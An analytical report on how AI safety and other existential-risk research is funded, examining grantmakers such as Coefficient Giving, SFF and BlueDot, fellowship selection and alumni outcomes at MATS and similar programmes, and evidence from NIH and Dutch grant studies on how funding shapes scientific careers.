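Coefficient used to aim to decide on its career grants in six weeks, whereas BlueDot Impact says it needs two, a real improvement for someone living on savings. On its *Career Transition Grants* page, BlueDot also says it expects plans to change, and that recipients may use the money to test an uncertain career path or establish themselves as independent contributors. These terms give recipients a good deal of freedom to choose their topics. However, the programme funds transitions, and a researcher who wants a fourth year of independent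 work may struggle to describe it as one.

Organisations get much longer funding commitments than individuals. The general support BlueDot receives and Epoch's renewed grant both last three years, while the Seed Grants BlueDot makes last a year at most. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, offers at least $200,000, the maximum for BlueDot's grants to individuals. An independent researcher who wants several years of security therefore has good reason to found an organisation and hire people, even if she would rather do research.

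SFF sometimes funds individual researchers much as it funds organisations. In 2025 it recommended general support grants of $202,000 to $258,000 each for research led by David Lorell, James Payor and John Wentworth, with an existing charity receiving the money on each researcher's behalf. The three grants made up about 2% of the round, and each was several times the average Career Transition Grant.

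Small grants can lead to much larger ones. In *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Manifund describes how four regrantors gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund chose this example while raising money for more regranting, so it doesn't show how often such grants succeed. It also doesn't show that Timaeus would have failed without the money, since its founders might have found another donor a few months later.

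### Which risks and which topics

AI receives most of the money, even from funders with a wider remit. In 2025 it accounted for 82% to 89% of the funding SFF recommended, depending on how one counts organisations that work on several subjects. Biosecurity received roughly 7%, nearly all of it for SecureDNA ($1.5 million), which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and SecureBio ($754,000). No recipient was recognisably a nuclear weapons group. The closest was probably the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which received $30,000 and studies how people could eat after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

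Biosecurity is better off at Coefficient, where its budget has grown almost as fast as the one for AI.

| Coefficient's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168m | $351m | On track for over $1,000m |
| Biosecurity | $30m | $65m | Over $150m by September |

Coefficient's biosecurity spending in 2025 was more than 25 times SFF's. A biosecurity researcher may therefore depend on Coefficient even more than an AI safety researcher does, at least if she wants money from donors concerned with extinction. Public health agencies and universities also fund work on outbreaks, so she has some alternatives if she can present her research in their terms. Manifund's table covers only AI safety, so it can't be used to calculate an index for biosecurity.

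Nuclear risk and general existential-risk studies lost two possible sources of funding in 2026. Since 2023, Giving What We Can, an organisation that advises donors, had divided its fund for catastrophic risks between the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that both of these funds are closing. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements for evaluation, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. The Long-Term Future Fund's successor concentrates on AI. The Long-Term Future Fund had also given mostly to AI in its last few years, but its remit allowed grants to people who studied volcanoes or compared several risks.

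The balance of funding between AI safety topics can change quickly. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted that year's grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) by research topic. It found $28 million for technical AI safety, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks that test what AI models can do. The rest went to interpretability (the study of how models work inside), robustness, forecasting and several other subjects. Funding for technical work other than evaluations fell from $62 million in 2022 to $43 million in 2023 and a projected $11 million in 2024.

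The analyst spent a few hours on the count, classified most grants by their names alone and expected errors. A larger problem is that Coefficient later put its technical safety giving for 2024 at $46 million, $18 million more than the analyst had found. The analyst did the count before the year ended, and the two totals may use different definitions. If none of the missing money went to evaluations, their share would fall from 68% to about 41%. Evaluations would still have been a large part of the total, but the claim that they took two-thirds of it is unreliable.

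Most of the grants for evaluations followed a call for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The call is a fairly direct example of a funder setting an agenda, although it doesn't show whether researchers changed subjects to get the money or were already doing such work. Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back the organization's giving, but also that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

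The next call was broader and much larger. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP Research Areas* (2025) describes 21 areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star. Technical safety giving rose to $157 million that year. Publishing these preferences saved people from writing applications that had little chance of success. But researchers choosing between projects would very likely have noticed them, so the topics of the funded projects are poor evidence of what researchers would have chosen for themselves.

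### Public money

Government programmes could reduce the field's dependence on a few donors, but some of them take money from the same donors. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund independent alignment research worldwide. The project has over £27 million, but not all of it is government money. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, both in Manifund's table, as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a contribution of $7.5 million, roughly a fifth of the total at recent exchange rates.

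A 2026 call for research on the safety of many interacting AI systems had a similar mixture of backers: the British research agency ARIA, Google DeepMind, Google's charitable arm, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation. It offered up to $10 million in total, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, with help from the government's AI standards centre. The programme funds university-led research on how to interpret, control and test AI systems. Its second cycle offers about $1.5 million per award for one year, and only US universities can apply. For professors, it is a serious alternative to Coefficient. Independent researchers can apply only if a university takes them on, and a one-year award is too short to fund most doctoral students until they finish their degrees.

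### Refusals and influence

Lists of grants omit rejected applicants, but a few small programmes publish enough to estimate their number. In 2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed under Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, or about 6%. Reviewers had endorsed 91 of the projects, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Both programmes were new and open to anyone, so their acceptance rates may be unusually low.

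Nobody could calculate such a rate for most of the money, even with full access to the files. When a grantmaker finds a founder and helps design the project, there may have been no application and no rejected rival. Coefficient has moved towards this kind of grantmaking. Muehlhauser explains that his team had to close a call for proposals to free up staff to create new organisations. He also lists reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still be short of money, such as that it is looking for other donors or waiting for a grantmaker to have time for it. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from ones where Coefficient judged the work to be bad.

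People who never applied are even harder to count. Some will have assumed that a funder wouldn't like their topic, and others will have taken a secure job because they couldn't wait for an answer.

The records also don't show how far money influenced what grantees wrote. SFF gives "general support" as the purpose of its 2025 recommendations, whether for a whole organisation or for one programme within it. A grantee with general support may still write with the next grant in mind. In his 2025 letter, Coefficient's chief executive warns of a related danger, that funders may treat grantees "almost like subcontractors" in their strategy. To measure how often that happens, a researcher would need to compare grantees' original plans with the projects they carried out, but those plans are mostly in private emails and funders' files.

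## Where fellows and grantees go next

Researchers' jobs after a grant or fellowship are easier to trace than what they would have written without it. Several AI safety programmes have tracked their alumni. The best documented is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which pairs junior researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London.

Fellowships now train a lot of people for a small field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, has estimated that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Some fellows will go back to a degree and others will do two programmes, but employers would still have to grow very fast to hire the rest.

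### Getting in

MATS (2026) is an unsigned website that analyses how MATS chose fellows for its summer 2026 cohort. The writer was probably a member of staff or a contractor, since they had MATS's application records and mentor ratings and recommended changes for the next cohort. An AI coding assistant seems to have done much of the work, because the text includes notes such as "Saved to project memory". The text contradicts its tables in several places, and the plain counts of applicants are the most reliable part.

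Those counts are in MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | A language model removed people clearly below a minimum standard |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | Mostly scores from a language model |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | Mentors |
| Offered a place | 126 | Mentors' rankings and the number of places |

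The other 63 people mentors had ranked went on a waiting list. About 6% of applicants got an offer. In an earlier comment, Kidd gave the acceptance rate as about 15%.

The language model's scores removed more people than any other step. According to MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, the score in the largest track, for experimental research, was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 for directly relevant experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. An applicant who earns 8 out of 10 on everything would total 8 if her experience is directly relevant, but 6.4 if it is distant (0.5 × 4.8 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.15 × 8). The lower total would put her behind someone who earns 7 on everything and already works on the subject.

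Other parts of the process also favour insiders. A reference from an AI safety organisation predicted selection better than any other type of reference. MATS scored applicants on "ToC alignment", which presumably means how well their theory of change (how they expect their work to reduce risk) fits the programme's. After the programme, mentors rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skill. A programme that exists to reduce a risk has good reason to want people who care about it, but selecting them partly explains any agreement among its alumni.

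Mentors have the final say on which fellows they take. Kidd explains that they volunteer their time, that MATS cannot make them take fellows they don't want, and that they are the programme's "main client". MATS, in turn, chooses the mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Advisers rated the mentors, and MATS generally accepted those with an average of at least 7 out of 10, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. An applicant with an unusual question therefore needs a mentor who finds it interesting and whose own research the advisers approve of.

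A determined mentor can also get people past the central screen. Neel Nanda, who studies how AI models work internally, runs a separate selection process. Fourteen of his trainees had failed the scoring stage, but about eight of them still ended up on a mentor's list.

Applying takes time that not everyone has. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant reports spending about two hours on a strong essay for each mentor's group, compared with MATS's estimate of 45 to 90 minutes. The older process could take even longer. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an unusual case of interviews with twelve mentors and offers from five. The applicant then took a different opportunity.

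The fellowship usually means moving for three months with no job at the end. MATS provides housing and paid $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, and 30% of the alumni it surveyed would have come unpaid. Presumably most of the other 70% needed some pay, so the stipend probably allows more people to come. Non-citizens can generally visit the United States for only three months at a time but can do independent research in London for up to six, which is one reason MATS ran much of its four-month extension there. Alumni surveys leave out people who never took part because they couldn't leave a child, a sick parent or a steady salary.

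### What the alumni counts show

Two of the four main counts of where fellows go next come from MATS. The third is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which is based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. For the fourth, BlueDot Impact staff looked up everyone they had accepted onto a 2022 course on AI alignment.

| Group | Method | People covered | Found in the field |
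|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2021–2023 | Survey in 2024 | 72 replies, a 46% response | 78% |
| MATS extension, 2024 | Surveys and interviews about five months later | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time, 22% partly |
| Nine fellowships | LinkedIn profiles | 647 | About 80%, by informal judgement |
| BlueDot course, 2022 | Online search and a survey in 2024 | 342 | 36% |

In the first survey, MATS found that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment or on methods for keeping AI systems under control. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people, 21 of whom were independent. The independent category doesn't separate people on a year's grant from people living on savings. The 78% therefore shows how many people were still doing the work, but it is much weaker evidence of how many could count on doing it a year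 later.

With a response rate of 46%, about 85 alumni did not reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. The true share is probably below 78%, because people whose careers are going well tend to be more willing to tell the programme about it.

The MATS extension gave fellows four more months to finish their research. To get in, they needed a mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Of the 36 fellows, 18 answered the later survey. Six of them were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes and three had no job. MATS's summary gives the share working at technical safety organisations as 6%, while the body of its report gives about 17%. The second figure is more likely to be correct, since it makes the categories add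 up to 18 people.

MATS acknowledges that three people without work is a very small number. But they had passed several rounds of selection, and MATS considered their unemployment a partial failure of how it prepared people to leave. In a survey at the end of the extension, 30% to 50% of respondents raised concerns about funding and stability. Most of those considering independent research worried about its stability.

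Clay's 80% figure covers more programmes but is based on a looser method. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and describes his judgement as "eyeballing it a bit". His data also include people still in a fellowship, who could hardly be counted as having left the field. He could only find people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which risks survivorship bias because people who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to list it.

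MATS also says, in a recruitment post, that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. The agreement with Clay is mildly reassuring, but a third of his profiles are from MATS, and in both counts someone in or near the field decided what qualifies.

The newest survey is the hardest to use. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied to MATS, and the unsigned website analyses 106 of the responses. By its percentages, 101 of the 106 are at AI safety organisations and 86 are at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI, so at least 81 would have to be in both groups. Someone on a company's safety team might reasonably count as both, but it is very unlikely that four-fifths of MATS alumni work at these companies, so the columns probably contain a coding error. The accompanying text gives a different range for AI safety organisations, from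 50% to more than 80%, although the lowest figure in the table is 83%.

According to the same website, MATS helps people mainly through connections and credentials, and alumni mention skills less often. But in its table, improved skills have the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The website's conclusion holds only if the last three are added together, and the same person may have chosen all of them. The survey is decent evidence that alumni value skills as well as connections and credentials, but it is poor evidence of where they work.

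These problems are common. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, using AI for the first search and checking each figure herself. Only two had published the response rate for the survey behind their results, and only one had published the full cost per outcome. LASR Labs, a London research programme, reported in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it had published no impact report. BlueDot claimed that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" but did not define an impactful role. After the audit, the training programme ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in funding applications.

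### Gross and counterfactual effects

None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. BlueDot's course shows how much such a comparison can matter, because its staff published enough to separate the people they could count from those they might have influenced.

BlueDot's staff offered 342 people places on the course, and judged from the applications that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. Two years later, they found 123 working on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105. But 85 of those 105 had written on their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had at least tentative plans for doing so. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. The staff believed that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course.

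The course therefore added about 20 people to the field, or one in six of the 123 in the headline figure. It cost £440 per student, or about £150,000 in all, which is around £1,200 for each of the 123 and £7,500 for each person added. Even £7,500 would be remarkably cheap, so the course could still have been a very good use of money.

The estimate of 20 could be too high or too low. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 drew a lot of attention to AI, so some people with no plans in January of that year would probably have become interested anyway. But some of the 85 might have given up without the course. If half of the 20 would have entered regardless and a fifth of the 85 would have dropped out, the true effect would be 10 + 17, or 27 people.

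BlueDot also says it helped the 85 find good jobs sooner. If it saved them three months each on average, the field gained about 21 years of work, roughly what the other 20 people would contribute in one year. Kidd makes a similar argument for MATS, which aims mainly to speed up talented people already heading for the field. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

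Alumni are not very reliable judges of this. In the same survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, which could mean anything from a vague doubt to near certainty. The 30% who would have come unpaid concern Thomas-Walters, since people that motivated would probably have found another way into the field. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as the programme's effect.

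Alumni cannot say whether an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken their job. If one would have, the programme has changed the fellow's career but has not enlarged the field. How often this happens depends on what employers lack. Thomas-Walters cites a review that found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If that is right, another junior researcher adds less than a placement rate implies. Programmes can also help employers by screening candidates, which saves time even when the same person would have got the job.

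### Comparing people on either side of the cut

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed. This is a regression discontinuity design, which researchers have used to study early-career grants. It assumes that applicants near the cutoff are nearly alike, so a large difference between the two groups probably comes from the programme. She suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are usually visible online, so the study wouldn't need a survey.

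The assumption seems fairly safe because selection is so noisy. In three earlier MATS cohorts, information in the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. These results somewhat overstate the noise, since MATS could only check people it had admitted, which excluded the weakest applicants. But they suggest that the lowest-ranked applicant admitted and the highest-ranked one rejected are often interchangeable.

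At MATS, comparing people just above and below the language model's threshold would reveal very little, because mentors almost never chose anyone from the bottom of the group that passed. The waiting list is more promising. Mentors had ranked all 189 people at that stage, of whom 126 got offers and 63 did not. With groups of this size, a study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, such as 80% still in the field against 60%. Pooling four cohorts would lower the detectable difference to about 10 points. Some of the 126 were mentors' clear favourites, so a careful study would use only the lower-ranked offers and would need more cohorts. It would also need consent or another legal basis for using old applications, and a definition of success fixed before the researchers looked at the data.

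Some rejected applicants reapply, and others go to a different fellowship. About 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. The study would therefore compare MATS with people's next-best option, which is the comparison a funder needs when deciding whether to expand MATS. But it could find almost no effect for any one programme even if closing all of them would do great harm.

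Another objection is that averages hide the few people who have the most impact. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good thought that the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that those three are never near the cut-off. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, says that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If so, that one case might outweigh dozens of ordinary placements. Thomas-Walters replies that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both views could be right about different people, and a study of applicants near the cut-off would not settle the question.

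Some commenters wanted MATS to go further and choose one cohort by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen, that results would take 6 to 18 months, and that a weaker cohort could be a serious loss if powerful AI is only a few years away. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to last year's waiting list. Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but published none of them. The largest funder may therefore know much more about that impact than applicants and other donors do.

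### Companies, non-profits, governments and doctorates

Clay found that most of the alumni still in AI safety worked at non-profits, so their salaries probably depend on the same donors who pay for fellowships. Some alumni start non-profits themselves. According to a later recruitment post, MATS has had 446 fellows, and around 10% of alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, some of them companies.

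The number who join AI companies is hard to establish. MATS advertises more than 200 alumni at employers that include companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but also the UK government's AI Security Institute and non-profits such as METR. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of his sample, or around 30 people, worked at frontier companies outside their safety teams, but he did not publish a figure for the safety teams.

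Critics worry most about capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful. In MATS's 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents chose this category, while 35 had alignment or control jobs. MATS's later records of where alumni worked showed eight safety jobs for each capabilities job. The two counts cover different people and dates, but the survey's lower share of capabilities jobs is what one would expect if people who took such jobs were less likely to reply. It is also unclear what counts as capabilities work. MATS eventually listed three alumni who had chosen the category, including two late respondents. Two worked at Anthropic, one on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities, and the other on "alignment and pretraining". The third worked at an incubator on start-ups meant to improve safety.

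People who wanted company jobs did not always get them. In its 2024 extension, MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier lab and had done so five months later. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. Doctoral programmes seemed easier to get into, although a doctorate takes years and many people in the field expect powerful AI to arrive first.

Little of this data covers government. Some MATS alumni work at the UK institute, and others told MATS in 2024 that they wanted to work on AI policy in the US government, but neither MATS nor Clay reports what share went into government overall. The policy fellowships in Clay's sample would be the natural place to look for people who did.

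The Future of Life Institute has tried to influence where its fellows go. According to its *Technical PhD Fellowships* page, the fellowships cover five years of tuition, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and $10,000 for research costs. In return, a fellow agrees to donate half of her gross pay if, within two years of finishing, she joins a company that is racing to build human-level or more capable AI and isn't pushing for strong binding regulation. The money would go to a charity that she and the institute both accept. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the condition applies even to their safety teams. A fellow earning $400,000 would donate $200,000 a year, as much as her entire stipend for the doctorate.

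The institute says it wants a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. The condition probably makes fellows less inclined to please a future employer. It also heavily penalizes fellows who disagree with the funder about whether safety researchers should work at these companies, a question that divides the field. A fellow can still choose any topic within the institute's definition of AI existential safety, but she is less free to choose where she works next.

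New applicants no longer have this option. According to its *Fellowships* page, the Future of Life Institute is not accepting applications in autumn 2026 for its doctoral, postdoctoral or US-China governance fellowships while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening applications. The doctoral programme was already small, with eight fellows listed for 2022, three for 2023 and two each for 2024 and 2025. But five years of funding is rare in this field, and the pause leaves new researchers with fewer alternatives to a string of short awards.

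### Second fellowships and departures

Many people take more than one short award. Of Clay's 647 profiles, 139 (21.5%) listed at least one other fellowship, including 72 (11.1%) that listed a later one. About 20% of fellows from ERA, a Cambridge programme, went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% from MATS. The true figures are probably higher, because recent fellows have had little time for a second programme and people often leave less prestigious ones off their profiles.

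Clay was surprised that so many people took another fellowship after one that should have led directly to a job. A commenter suggested more charitably that some people need three months to change careers and others need six. On LinkedIn, someone who needs more time looks the same as someone who couldn't find a job. In MATS's extension survey, though, a few fellows were wondering whether to do MATS again as their best realistic option, which sounds more like a shortage of jobs than a wish for more training. But only 12.4% of Clay's sample had done a fellowship beforehand, so these programmes were still bringing in plenty of new people.

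None of these cohorts comes from a dedicated biosecurity or nuclear fellowship, so the results may not apply to those fields. Biosecurity fellows can look for work in public health agencies, hospitals or the pharmaceutical industry, and nuclear fellows in government or older policy institutes. They may have more ways to stay in work related to their subject, but neither field has an equivalent of the AI companies competing to hire people with relevant skills.

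Least is known about the people who leave. By BlueDot's count, 219 of its 342 participants were not in full-time AI safety work, but BlueDot does not report what they did instead. Some may have been students, and others may have come to disagree with the field's arguments. The cohorts also track fellows, and those who later lived on individual grants appear only as "independent" researchers, with no record of how many grants they had or who refused the next one.

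The few comments MATS published from unhappy alumni suggest different reasons for leaving. One felt out of place in the AI safety community after the programme and lost some interest, but said this might have been useful to learn. Another had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints, and had tried living on short-term grants but found it too stressful. Kidd points out that someone rejected by Harvard or Google can usually go to another good university or company, whereas a rejected AI safety researcher may have to return to an ordinary technology job or start a doctorate.

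## What comparisons in other sciences show

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of how grants or fellowships affect existential-risk researchers. The effects of funding are much better documented in medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, scores its applications and mostly funds those above a cut-off. Economists have linked NIH records to publications and tax returns.

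Several of the best studies concern the R01, the NIH's standard grant for running an independent laboratory. An R01 usually lasts three to five years. Some economists call that short, but almost all grants to independent researchers on existential risk are shorter.

### Longer grants and riskier projects

In the mid-1990s the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research funder, typically appointed investigators for an initial five years. They could drop a project that wasn't working and start another. If HHMI decided not to renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years so the scientist could look for other money without closing her laboratory. The NIH paid for a stated project, and the money stopped if the grant wasn't renewed.

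According to an economic model by Gustavo Manso, a funder that wants people to test unproven ideas should tolerate early failure and reward success later. A researcher who could lose her income after one bad result will sensibly choose a project that is sure to produce something. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested this by comparing 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who worked in the same fields and still needed other grants, especially from the NIH. They removed scientists who had no close counterpart in the other group, weighted the rest so that the two groups had similar records before the appointments, and compared how each group's output changed.

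By the study's preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many in the top 1% by citations. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before the appointment. HHMI could have got the extra successes by choosing people who were about to do well, but the extra failures are harder to explain that way and suggest that the scientists took more risks.

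The two groups performed about equally for the first three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. HHMI's first review was lenient, which suited this delay. It ended about 16% of appointments, and a scientist's publications made no detectable difference to the outcome. The second review ended 28%, and publications mattered a good deal.

Azoulay and colleagues attribute the results mainly to these incentives, but HHMI also gave its scientists generous budgets, and per dollar they published no more than scientists on NIH grants. The study cannot fully separate the effects of patience from those of money, expert feedback and a free choice of project. Scientists on NIH grants also had more freedom than the rules suggest. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of his three proposed projects. He put almost all his effort into that project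 anyway, and it won him a share of the Nobel prize in 2007. By his own account, he would have lost his funding if the project had failed.

HHMI chose these scientists from nominees of major universities, and many were already established and close to tenure. Someone who has held only one fellowship has a much shorter record, so funding her for five years would be riskier. But the basic incentive should be stronger for her. She can hardly start a two-year project on a six-month grant, and a funder that judges her after six months will miss any benefit that takes four years to appear. In AI safety, people who expect powerful AI within a few years may still reasonably prefer quick results. That argument is weaker for nuclear risk, which is already eighty years old.

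The study also measures only one part of independence, scientists' willingness to try unusual projects. HHMI had no position on which genes mattered, so the result is weak evidence that long grants would make people more willing to contradict a funder.

### Applicants on either side of a cut-off

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got into MATS with those who narrowly missed. Researchers have already made this kind of comparison with academic grants. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Veni, a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who recently finished a doctorate. The Matthew effect is the tendency for early success to bring further success, even to people who were no better than their rivals. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

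| Later outcome | Narrowly missed a Veni | Narrowly won a Veni |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next grant in the series | 40% | 59% |
| Won that grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Narrow winners and narrow losers of the Veni grant had nearly identical review scores, so luck probably decided who got the money. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the Veni itself. The grant helped their careers, but publications and citations showed no jump at the cut-off, so it did not measurably improve their research.

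Part of the gap arose because losers were less likely to apply for the next grant. Based on the table, about 44% of winners who applied got it, compared with 25% of losers. If losers had applied as often as winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won the next grant instead of 10%. The lower application rate therefore explains roughly a third of the gap, and winners' higher success rate explains the rest. Reviewers may have treated the first grant as evidence of talent, or the grant may have given winners time to write better proposals.

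*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that some advantage for past winners is reasonable because researchers differ in quality. But at the Dutch cut-off, the winners had shown no more ability than the losers. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* reports a similar pattern in the United Kingdom, where winners later raised more research income but had no overall advantage in output. Women were an exception, as those who won gained more citations and influence than those who did not.

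*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss added an estimated 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH's records over the next ten years. But those who remained did better than the winners. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. They had less NIH money than the winners at first, although the gap closed in the second five years.

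Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-missers did better only because the weaker ones had left. They removed winners with few highly cited papers from the comparison until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-missers still came out ahead, so the setback itself may have pushed some of them to improve. However, the estimates that best support a causal effect were only just statistically significant.

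For science as a whole, the higher hit rate of near-missers who stay may roughly offset the loss of those who leave. Suppose that 80 of 100 winners stay active but only 69 of 100 near-missers do, and that everyone who stays publishes the same number of papers. With the hit rates that Wang and colleagues found, the near-missers would produce about 4% more highly cited papers in total. Funders might therefore see no damage, even though 11 more near-missers than winners had lost the careers they trained for.

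Some of those people may have stayed in science. Bol and colleagues found that neither leaving academia nor moving abroad explained why unsuccessful Dutch applicants applied less. They had jobs but had stopped competing. A Dutch postdoc or an American assistant professor who loses one competition usually still has a salary while preparing for the next, but an independent existential-risk researcher may have only savings. A refusal would probably push more people out of existential-risk research, and fewer would remain to benefit from anything they learned from it.

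The Dutch case is a good match in another respect, because one programme was the main source of money for the country's young scientists. An early grant may matter even more in a field where a few funders look for a track record and ask one another for references. Bol and colleagues suggest a free remedy: telling rejected applicants how close they came. A programme such as grantmaking.ai, which turned down dozens of projects that its reviewers had endorsed, could easily do that.

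### When a renewal comes late

Funders can damage careers even when they approve a grant. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) looked only at R01 grants that the NIH renewed. Between 2005 and 2018, more than a fifth of these had a gap of over 30 days between the old funding and the new. Tham and colleagues linked university payrolls to tax records and compared what happened to people in the affected laboratories with what happened to people in laboratories whose funding arrived on time.

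In laboratories with only one R01 grant, a gap in funding raised the chance that someone would have no US job by 3 percentage points, or about 40%. The increase was 6.1 points for doctoral students and postdocs, while faculty showed no effect. About half of the additional people without US jobs seem to have left the country for good, and most of the group published less than before. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a gap.

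Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones. One likely reason is that nobody in the laboratory knows during the gap whether the grant will be renewed, so people have to decide early whether to leave. One laboratory head described a technician who had already started another job by the time the money arrived.

Laboratories with two or more R01s showed no effect on either employment or pay. Having another grant still running protected their staff, even though that grant also came from the NIH. In a field with one dominant donor, a non-profit that cannot find a second large funder could therefore protect its staff from delays by asking Coefficient Giving for two overlapping grants instead of one. Overlap would help much less if Coefficient lost interest in the organisation, because it could let both grants lapse. Overlapping grants would also not make the staff any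 freer to criticise Coefficient.

An independent researcher with one grant is in much the same position as a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, but has no employer who might cover a few weeks' pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round takes about five months to reach a decision, so someone whose grant ends early in that period could easily face a funding gap longer than 90 days.

The finding on lost earnings probably applies less well to these fields. A machine-learning researcher who leaves AI safety can often earn more in an ordinary technology job, so a late payment may lead her to leave the field without reducing her income. Specialists in nuclear arms control have fewer such offers. The estimates also come from grants that were delayed but not cancelled. Since 2025 the US government has cancelled many research grants before their end dates, and cancellations would presumably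 drive out more people than late payments, perhaps including some faculty.

### The price of changing a scientist's subject

The NIH funds research on topics that scientists choose, but it also issues calls for work on topics it has chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used scientists' responses to these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what they study. If a scientist ignores a generous call on an unfamiliar topic and answers a modest one close to her usual work, her choice gives some idea of how reluctant she is to switch topics.

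Myers found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly was expensive, although his figures vary between versions. In a draft abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds. In LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), he wrote that scientists would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant provides. In the published paper's abstract, he called the amount "substantial" without giving a figure. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, scientists were much more responsive to funding calls that closely matched their existing work.

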